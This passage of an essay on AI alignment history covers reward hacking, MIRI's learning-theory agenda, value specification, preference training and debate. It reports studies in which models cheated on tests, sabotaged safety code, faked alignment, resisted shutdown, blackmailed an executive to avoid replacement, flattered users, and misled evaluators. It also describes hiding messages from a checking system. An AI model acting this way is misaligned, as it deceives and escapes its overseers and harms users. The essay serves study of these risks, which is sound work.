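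Turner objected to Paul Christiano's 2016 essay on prosaic AGI that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that is trying to get reward. Christiano agreed that it need only produce one that gets a lot of reward in situations like those in training, but he didn't think anybody knew how to choose rewards that would produce a system that carries out human wishes. The two views are compatible. If reward has unpredictable effects on a system's goals, designers have less reason to worry that it will seek reward in particular, but they have to worry more generally that it will have goals they didn't intend.

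Turner's argument also doesn't rule out systems that seek reward. If an agent tries a hack during training and it succeeds, the same formula makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Language models are trained on text about tests and graders before they receive any reward, so they already have the concept that the sandwich robot lacked. During an evaluation, the Hugging Face agents apparently went looking for the scorer. A system that only repeats rewarded habits seems less likely to do that than one that has learned to pursue a high score.

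In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also developed behaviors that no reward had encouraged. It became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12 percent of cases.

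The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that made cheating acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. Both models had earned reward for the same cheats, so no one could have predicted from the reward function that they would generalize so differently. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is the kind of system that does such things, while one with permission learns only how to get past the tests.

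*School of Reward Hacks*, also from 2025, found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. It trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with the keywords a grader was looking for. The model later sometimes tried to avoid being shut down. Both experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn, so their percentages don't carry over to ordinary products.

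### Outcomes and inner goals

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it described outcomes and made no claims about what goes on inside a network. It defined an accident by its result, and its account of reward hacking requires only that training finds behavior with a high score. The boat's circling had the same effect on the race whether or not the system wanted points.

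Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could be confident that a system was learning "our true goals", and not superficially similar ones that would diverge in a case no one had discovered. The story of the tank classifier, which learned to judge brightness instead of detecting tanks, has the same structure as the maze with red doors. Taylor and colleagues treated this mainly as a problem of teaching a system what people want, and did not develop the possibility that a system could receive the right objective and adopt another.

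The defense works for reward hacking but not for the sphere agent, which is a counterexample even when judged only by outcomes. Its reward was correct and the agent could earn it, yet its behavior scored worse than chance. Amodei and colleagues would have classified this as distributional shift, where they expected harm from bad judgment based on insufficient data. That account describes a system with the right goal but mistaken beliefs about how to reach it, so it doesn't fit well with an agent that carries on when it can see it is losing points.

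The premise could still hold if "specification" were defined more broadly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as parts of the specification, along with the reward function. On that definition, putting every coin at the end of the level was a specification error, and so was never pairing the sphere agent with a bad partner. This usage is defensible, but it makes almost any training failure a specification error, and designers still have to find out which part of the specification to change.

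*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) recommends tracing each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction between them, rather than automatically blaming the objective. It also notes that a difference between the system's criterion and the human one isn't enough to show a serious defect, since a criterion that doubles every score leaves the best policy unchanged. Different failures need different remedies. OpenAI could have fixed the boat by rewarding it for finishing the race. The sphere agent needed a wider range of partners. The cheating model in Anthropic's experiment became much less dangerous after a change to its instructions, even though the faulty reward stayed in place.

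## The assumption that human concepts would be hard to teach

Every objective uses concepts such as "vase", "mess" or "sandwich", and a learning system has to learn what they mean. In 2016, systems usually learned this from labeled examples. Taylor and colleagues imagined teaching a system what a screwdriver is with 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 scans of other objects. The scans may not determine whether an extremely tiny screwdriver counts, and a learner usually fills such gaps with the simplest rule that separates the two sets.

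Three of MIRI's eight problems concern the difficulty of teaching human concepts: getting a system to ask about ambiguous cases, giving it conservative concepts, and having it imitate a trusted person. MIRI's researchers assumed that ordinary machine learning wouldn't do any of this reliably, so someone would have to invent special methods.

### Learning with the option "don't know"

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after some initial period, because a single mistake in a safety-critical system can be a catastrophe. Most statistical methods guarantee much less. Conformal prediction, for instance, outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time. A classifier that sorts 1,000 photographs a day would therefore produce about 50 sets a day without the right label. The guarantee also holds only if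 new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. In the story of the army's tank classifier, it would no longer hold once the Soviets learned of the classifier and began to disguise their tanks.

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh published in 2008, came closer. Taylor's 2016 talk presents it as a game. The learner starts with a set $H$ of candidate models, one of which, $h^*$, is correct. On each round it receives an input $x$ and has two choices:

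- It can give an answer. If the answer differs from $h^*(x)$ by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the learner loses the whole game.
- It can output $\bot$, which means "don't know". A person then supplies a label.

The goal is never to lose and to output $\bot$ only a limited number of times.

If $H$ is small, the learner can keep every model that fits the labels so far, answer when they all agree, and otherwise ask. The army's training photographs showed Soviet tanks on sunny days and American tanks on cloudy days. Suppose the classifier considers four rules for calling a tank Soviet: the tank has a Soviet shape (the correct rule), the day is sunny, both are true, or at least one is true. All four rules fit every training photograph.

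| New photograph | Shape | Sun | Both | Either | Output | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | All four |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | American | Soviet | Don't know | Shape, Both |
| American tank, sunny | American | | American | | American | Shape, Both |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | | American | | Don't know | Shape |

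After two "don't know" answers, only the correct model remains, so the classifier never asks again and never makes a mistake. With $k$ models it can ask at most $k-1$ times, or three times here, because each label removes at least one wrong model and never the correct one. This guarantee holds for any order of the photographs, even if an adversary chooses them.

This version assumes that labels are always right. In Taylor's version, each model gives a probability, and the person's label is like the toss of a weighted coin. Suppose one model gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of being labeled Soviet, another gives it 60 percent, and the first is correct. A single label is weak evidence, and it takes about 20, on average, to favor the correct model by 100 to 1. The learner can still succeed with high probability, but it needs more labels.

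### Why the guarantee fails for neural networks

The limit of $k-1$ questions is only useful if $k$ is small. A toy network with ten weights, each stored in 16 bits, already has $2^{160}$ possible settings, or about $10^{48}$. Some large sets of candidate rules have enough structure to avoid this problem. If a rule is linear with five unknown weights and the labels are exact, the labels for five well-spread examples determine all the other answers. Nobody had found a similar shortcut for neural networks. They are so flexible that, among those that fit the training photographs, some will give different answers for almost any new photograph. A KWIK learner that kept all of those networks as candidates would ask about nearly everything.

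In ordinary learning theory, a learner can handle a large set of models because it is allowed to make mistakes. Given a million models, one of which is correct, it can predict whatever most of the remaining models predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those models, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A KWIK learner isn't allowed any mistakes, so it has to ask whenever the remaining models disagree. If each question eliminates only one model, it may have to ask 999,999 times.

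KWIK learning also requires the correct model to be in the set, a condition researchers call realizability. Suppose the army actually wants to know which side is using a tank, and the Americans have captured a Soviet one. On a sunny day, all four rules classify it as Soviet. The classifier gives the wrong answer without asking, because no rule in its set uses the markings on the tank. A larger set makes this error less likely but increases the number of questions. Taylor said in the talk that the actual universe won't be among a system's hypotheses, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

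One variant of KWIK learning could work when the correct model was not among its candidates, but Taylor and colleagues noted that the number of labels it needed could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear models. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require more than a billion labels.

Taylor tried a different approach. Let $Q(f)$ be the probability that the system initially gives to a labeling rule $f$, and let $P(f)$ be the probability it ought to give. She assumed that

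$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k} P(f) \quad \text{for every } f,$$

so the system may be badly wrong at the start but can't dismiss anything that deserves to be taken seriously. If the right rule deserves a probability of 0.5 and $k$ is 1,000, the system has to give it at least 0.0005. Ten labels that each double its odds would then raise it to about a third. In the talk, Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophic behavior under this assumption in at least some settings. But somebody still has to construct a $Q$ that satisfies it for concepts as complicated as human ones.

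### The burrito problem

Asking doesn't help if the system doesn't realize that a case is unusual, so a conservative concept is meant to exclude unusual cases from the start. *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with numbers on Arbital, a website where MIRI's researchers explained alignment problems. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, while 4, 14 and 28 aren't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also covers $9^{999}$, which is far larger than any of the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers only nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" covers seven. A list of just the four examples would be safest, but a system that used it could never produce anything new. A conservative concept has to be simple and also cover as little as possible.

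In the burrito problem, a system sees five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule for telling the two groups apart probably doesn't mention poison. The trainers could include a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin, and if they added an example with ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept, with a boundary drawn closely around the five good burritos, would exclude a poisoned one without the trainers having to think of every poison, because none of the five contained any. The boundary would have to apply to actual burritos and not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one.

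The same idea applies to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, before it considered building a machine to assemble one from molecules. If it found no good ordinary plan, it could flag the unusual step for the user.

Christiano (2016) replied that the proposal mixed two situations. In the first, the trainers hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. He thought this situation was hopeless. In the second, the trainers have a slow but trustworthy way to tell whether something is a burrito, and only want the system to avoid mistakes in predicting the result. In that case, he argued, a system that could learn which things were definitely burritos could make one of those, so a separate theory of conservative concepts would add little.

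Another suggestion, from a discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, was that the system should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing possible. Taylor and colleagues similarly proposed defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. This approach has the same weakness as KWIK learning. If none of the meanings the system considers excludes poison, a poisoned burrito will count as fine under all of them.

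### Imitating a trusted person

Robust imitation would avoid defining human concepts by having the system do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. Taylor and colleagues described a program that, after training on many of a particular person's answers, receives a question in ordinary language and has to answer as that person would. They wanted a measurable objective that scores better imitations higher, and a statistical guarantee that the answers eventually become reliably good.

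One candidate was a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to imitate a person and a second is trained to distinguish the imitations from the person's real answers. If the second network can detect bad grammar but not wrong content, the first only learns to write grammatical sentences. If the first network is much smarter than the second, it could also do things no human would do, as long as they were too subtle for the second to detect. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward that a person seems to be pursuing. It usually assumes that people pursue that reward more or less competently, but they often don't.

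Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be harder than learning engineering directly.

### Why the work stalled

Taylor led the work on the agenda and later published a personal account of why it had made little progress. She had developed some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification, but in retrospect they seemed to her like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but still only vaguely.

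She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that a solution existed. The usual argument for expecting one was that a current method had flaws and people somehow did better. MIRI's older agenda offered stronger grounds for expecting solutions. For example, a researcher could have a strong sense that some method would work in the limit before anyone found a theory of logical induction.

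The newer problems also lacked an agreed mathematical statement of success. Taylor wasn't sure that any recognizable statement existed for environmental goals, such as getting a real sandwich into a room. This was especially awkward for her because she preferred theory to experiments. She came to believe that several of the problems were philosophically hard, and that formalizing current ideas would fail because the ideas were confused.

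She also gives a more ordinary reason for the lack of results. She was officially in charge of the agenda but spent most of the period on other things, including logical induction and the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The lack of results is therefore weaker evidence that the problems were impossible than it would be if a team had worked on them full-time for years.

These difficulties had little to do with a wrong guess about future technology. KWIK learning already failed on the neural networks of 2016, and it would have failed on their successors even if developers had kept training classifiers from scratch. The agenda's broad condition about machine learning held, but its examples wrongly assumed that a system would learn each human concept separately from many labeled cases.

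### What pretraining supplied

A language model learns the word "burrito" from recipes, menus, restaurant reviews and reports of food poisoning. It can learn from these that people don't want a poisoned burrito, without needing one as a training example. In the number example, a learner can treat "prime" as a simple rule only if it already has the concept of a prime, and a pretrained model does. Pretraining thus helps determine which rules count as simple, a step that the work on conservative concepts left open.

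Pretraining also provides the measurable objective for imitation. If people give answer $y$ to a question with probability $p(y)$ and the model gives it with probability $q(y)$, the model's expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ measures how unpredictable people's answers are, and the model can't change it. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero if the model's probabilities match people's exactly and positive otherwise, so a better imitation has a lower loss. Developers didn't need a second network to judge the answers or a separate psychological model of each writer, since the same training produced whatever understanding of people the task required.

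MIRI wanted no significant mistakes, but pretraining doesn't guarantee this because it optimizes an average. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly, except that once in every 1,000 answers it gives a dangerous one that no person would give. This adds only about 0.001 to its loss, which would be hard to notice. The training text also comes from everyone who writes, including liars and people in a hurry, rather than from one trusted person with time to think. Preference training narrows the range of writers the model imitates, and later reinforcement learning moves it further away from imitation.

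### Barnett's argument about value specification

By 2023 GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should therefore conclude that alignment was somewhat easier than they had thought. He distinguished two reasons an assistant might not do what someone wants: the instructions may fail to capture the person's intentions, or the assistant may not want to follow them. Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that GPT-4 was evidence against the first being hard.

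His claim was about value specification, meaning producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He was careful to say that MIRI had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But a machine might understand human values and keep quiet or lie about them, so its understanding alone wouldn't give anyone such a function. GPT-4 came close to providing one, because people could describe an outcome to it and ask whether that outcome was good.

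Barnett's evidence included some of MIRI's best-known examples. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for his mother to get out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse and the magic broom, which floods the room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect language models to fail dramatically on a task like filling the cauldron.

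He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before AGI, too late to use that ability for alignment. Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early.

### Knowing values and caring about them

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting a particular goal into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made that goal larger and easier to get wrong. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine were possible but don't make it any more possible.

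Bensinger argued that beliefs should be easier to get right than preferences. A system with false beliefs about people will probably reason badly about other things too, so its developers have many chances to catch the defect. But a system can be just as good at astrophysics without caring about people, so its performance there wouldn't reveal the problem. One critic replied that developers can penalize bad behavior during training just as they penalize false statements. Bensinger responded that a system with an unrelated goal could behave well for its own reasons and score as highly as one that cared about people, which is essentially the worry about deceptive alignment.

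Another reply was based on the complexity of goals. Suppose training favors simple goals, so that a goal that takes $n$ bits to describe gets a weight of $2^{-n}$. In a crude model of the world, "do what people want" might take 1,000 bits and some undesirable goal 980. In a better model, they might take 40 and 20. Both are then much easier to describe, but the undesirable goal is still favored by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. These numbers are invented, and the gap could also shrink or reverse, but the example shows why understanding human values well doesn't by itself make a model likely to pursue them.

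Both sides can quote MIRI's older papers. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is the problem Barnett had in mind. Another version of the abstract makes Yudkowsky's point that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

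Barnett seems mostly right about the history. MIRI wrote a great deal about objectives that leave something out, and anyone who read those examples in 2016 would have been surprised by how rarely a chatbot takes a request that literally. It doesn't follow that alignment as a whole is much easier. Soares had said that most of the difficulty lay in aiming a powerful system at anything at all, and GPT-4 is weaker evidence about that. It is still some evidence, because GPT-4 carried out people's instructions as well as describing good behavior, and nobody could look inside it and show that it was merely predicting what a helpful assistant would do.

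Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows that a model can know an action is wrong and still take it. The study put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. More examples of wrong behavior would not have prevented the blackmail, since the models could already recognize it as wrong.

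### Edge cases under pressure

Barnett's proposal brings back the burrito problem in a different form. He imagined using a future model's judgments as a value function for another system to maximize. But maximizing a network's output amounts to searching for its mistakes, as Amodei and colleagues had warned about learned rewards. Taylor's talk illustrated such mistakes with an image classifier that correctly recognized a panda with 57 percent confidence, then labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the picture.

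*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that AI motivations might differ from human ones and still be good enough. It compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes that people wouldn't make but are still reliable enough for many real uses, including some outside their training data. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still describes relying on strange motivations in smarter-than-human systems as extremely dangerous. A poorly learned concept boundary matters more when the system searches harder near it. A chatbot that answers a question about burritos hardly searches at all, while an agent that tries thousands of plans may find one that produces a poisoned burrito.

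Some cases are difficult because the human concept doesn't cover them. Stuart Armstrong, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), called this "model splintering". Physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept was clearly continuous with the old one. A system that had learned the old concept perfectly from old textbooks would still have to extend it. Human text can't settle moral questions about situations nobody has yet thought about, so imitation gives a model a good starting point but not an answer.

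### Moral judgment and calibrated uncertainty since 2025

Models do well by human standards on familiar moral questions. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillon et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the ethics column of *The New York Times*. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing can make advice seem wise even when it isn't right.

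Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a less reassuring pattern in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. Most of the models they tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas. The models could therefore reverse their advice when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite action. People in the same experiments didn't do this. A function whose verdicts depend on the wording is a poor objective to maximize, even if most of those verdicts are sensible.

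Models have also learned a rough version of the "don't know" answer. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. This calibration came largely from pretraining, which penalizes a model for being confident and wrong, and nobody had to build a KWIK learner to get it.

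A calibrated model won't necessarily decline to answer when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Suppose a test instead deducts three points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ points from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 0.75.

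OpenAI published results for two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors with almost the same number of right answers, but it was still wrong more than half the time when it answered. The questions were deliberately hard, and stronger models have since replaced both, but the KWIK standard allows no wrong answers.

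KWIK learning also assumes that when the learner says "don't know", someone gives it a real label. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, which is roughly the behavior ambiguity identification was meant to produce, but it received only an automated reply.

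## The assumption that human judgment is sound but scarce

Like KWIK learning, the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems* assumes a person who gives the right answer when asked. The designer can't practically ask often, so the agent has to guess about the cases nobody looked at.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues treated careful evaluation as scarce. They warned that relying on quick signals, such as whether a cleaning robot has left visible dirt, makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because a thorough inspection might catch problems that those signals miss. They proposed combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones.

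"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as its main framework for limited oversight. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, say 10 percent, but is evaluated on all of them. The challenge is to learn from the unrewarded episodes too, because learning from the rewarded ones alone would be very slow.

Suppose a robot cleans 1,000 offices and the owner inspects 100 of them. The robot first trains a model to predict the result of an inspection from things it can observe. It might find that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor, and that visible dirt is nearly as good and can be checked without asking the owner. It then uses the model's predictions as rewards for the other 900 offices, giving less weight to predictions it is unsure about. It also learns from those offices how the world works, such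 as how long a floor takes to dry. In the version Amodei and colleagues found most interesting, the robot chooses which offices the owner inspects, so it can pick the ones it would learn most from.

The robot also has to learn when an easily measured signal stops being reliable. If it sweeps a mess under the rug, the floor looks clean but the inspection goes badly. Suppose it does this in 20 of the 1,000 offices. The chance that 100 random inspections miss all 20 is about $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent. With 200 inspections, it falls to about $0.8^{20}$, or 1 percent. More inspections solve the problem if the owner looks under the rug. If the owner never does, inspecting all 1,000 offices will still teach the robot that hiding a mess counts as cleaning.

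Amodei and colleagues suggested testing the idea on Atari games. An agent would rarely receive its real reward and would have to discover that the score on the screen predicts it. In a harder version, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described hierarchical reinforcement learning as a particularly promising way to make use of limited human feedback. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the work to sub-agents, which may delegate parts of it further. In an office cleaning system, for example, the top-level agent might assign the kitchen to one sub-agent and the meeting rooms to another. Each sub-agent gets frequent artificial rewards from the agent above it for finishing its part. The person only has to judge the overall result, and the top-level agent can learn from these infrequent judgments because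 it doesn't have to learn the cleaning itself. This saves human time by leaving part of the oversight to the top-level agent, but Amodei and colleagues noted that a sub-agent might act against that agent's goals, just as the top-level agent might act against the person's.

### The plagiarized story

In MIRI's informed oversight problem, the person overseeing the system may have plenty of time but lacks information. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a program rewarded for writing good novels could copy an existing one and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would find no match. Anyone who read the two books side by side would notice the plagiarism, but the overseer doesn't know which book to compare.

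The second example is less plausible, but in it intelligence doesn't help at all. One system draws pictures of cats, and another has to check that they contain no secret messages. The first system can encrypt a message and hide it in the finest details of the colors, which would look random anyway. Without the key, the second system has no effective way to tell these pictures from ones with no message.

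Taylor and colleagues discussed a proposal by Christiano that the system should output a report with each action. A report on a novel could list the books that the novel borrows from. The report should be informative even if it lowers the novel's score, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a novel that seems original earns 10 points, one exposed as a copy earns 0, and an honest report earns a bonus of 2. A system that has copied a novel gets 2 points if its report discloses the copying. If the report omits it, the system gets 10, and perhaps the bonus as well, because the reader can't tell that anything is missing. Nobody knew what a report should contain in general, either, since the system might do something wrong that the designers hadn't thought of.

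### Learning from human preferences

Within a year of *Concrete Problems*, two of its co-authors, Christiano and Amodei, helped to show that a small amount of human feedback could be enough to train agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents without giving them the reward for their task. The agents learned through preference training, in which people compared video clips one or two seconds long. To reduce the number of comparisons needed, the system selected pairs on which the predictions of several versions of the reward model differed, although on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

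| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (eight tasks) | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the real reward |
| Atari (seven games) | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, better than the real reward on one |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings, after less than an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of each episode |

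People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of these feedback labels took about five hours and would cost \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with \$25 for the computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

The feedback had to continue throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies.

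The method allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The reward model therefore assigns a 5 percent probability to the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious, so an occasional slip does little damage. This assumption doesn't correct for errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose raters prefer the worse of two answers 60 percent of the time because it sounds more confident. Under the standard formula for preference training, the reward model will learn to score the worse answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Collecting more comparisons would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

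The 2017 experiments already included an error of this kind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people rating it. OpenAI acknowledged that the method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. Raters might have caught the error with a second camera, but not with more clips from the same angle.

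### Two assumptions behind reward modeling

In November 2018, two months after DeepMind's framing appeared, researchers there proposed to build a whole alignment program on learned rewards. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, stated the two assumptions it needed:

1. A system can learn what users intend accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

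"Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" (2018) assumed that AI systems could learn users' intentions accurately enough to act on them. It based this assumption on the fact that most people can work out what others want, and on machine learning's success with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. It also suggested that a system that had already learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness might need much less human feedback. Results from pretraining have largely confirmed this.

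The second assumption, that checking a result is easier than producing it, lets people train a system to do things they can't do themselves. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can take an enormous search, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Leike and colleagues noted an exception for yes-or-no questions. Being told "yes, the bridge is safe" doesn't make it any easier to check whether it is. They argued that asking for an explanation as well solves this, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. Plagiarism is a more troublesome exception, since copying a novel is easier than discovering that somebody copied it.

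*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks too difficult for an unaided person to judge. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, people first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, so people can judge the assistants' work. They then use the assistants to evaluate the novel-writing agent, which might later help them evaluate something harder.

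Leike and colleagues warned that the assistants must cover every aspect of the result, because training could push a neglected aspect in any direction. None of the three assistants above, for example, would notice that the novel was a copy. The researchers also left open whether errors would accumulate. If each level kept 95 percent of the accuracy of the level below, ten levels would keep only about 60 percent ($0.95^{10}$). The researchers hoped that assistants could correct each other's mistakes, but said that success was not guaranteed.

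### How developers eased the shortage

Besides reward models, developers have since found two other ways to reduce the number of human judgments they need. The first is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces many of the human raters. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had a model choose between answers according to written principles. The second is to check programs and mathematical answers automatically, which requires no human or AI judge during training.

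With these methods, a reward model also learns its raters' mistakes, and an AI judge makes its own. Automatic checks are more reliable, but nobody has one for evaluating a research plan or advice about a divorce.

### Flattery and wrong approvals

A model is sycophantic when it tends to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The researchers also analyzed the human comparisons that developers use for training, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A preference model trained partly on such data chose a flattering answer over a brief, truthful correction 95 percent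 of the time. The model had learned to favor flattery because its human raters had mistakenly rewarded it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on human preferences changes people's ability to spot its errors. Subjects had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but much better at convincing people. The share of wrong answers that subjects approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, the models had learned to make up supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person would think of.

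In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it praise users' bad ideas and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so feedback was plentiful. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good results from its standard evaluations and a trial with users.

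Other people noticed the flattery within days, so human judgment can catch this fault, but people didn't catch it in the ratings that shaped the model. A person who has just received a compliment is a poor judge of it, while someone reading the same conversation online may find it ridiculous.

Helping people judge better is also hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a study in which people could research GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also got structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who already have an answer from a system they know is usually right.

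### Debate with human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different kind of help, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. In the plagiarism example, the opponent would name the book that the author copied, so the judge would only have to compare two texts. Or suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. If the opponent can show which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on, after ten rounds the judge has to check only one step. In theory, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, a judge with limited computing power can use perfectly played debates to settle far harder problems than it could solve alone. In practice, debaters don't play perfectly, and judges may prefer the better speaker even when that speaker is wrong.

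Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debate. Human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In some of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, which gave debate an advantage it may not have elsewhere.

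*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. The study covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half the judges started with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

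The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate clearly helped, but guessing between the two statements would be right 50 percent of the time. When the second question concerned a related fact instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

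### Weaker models as judges

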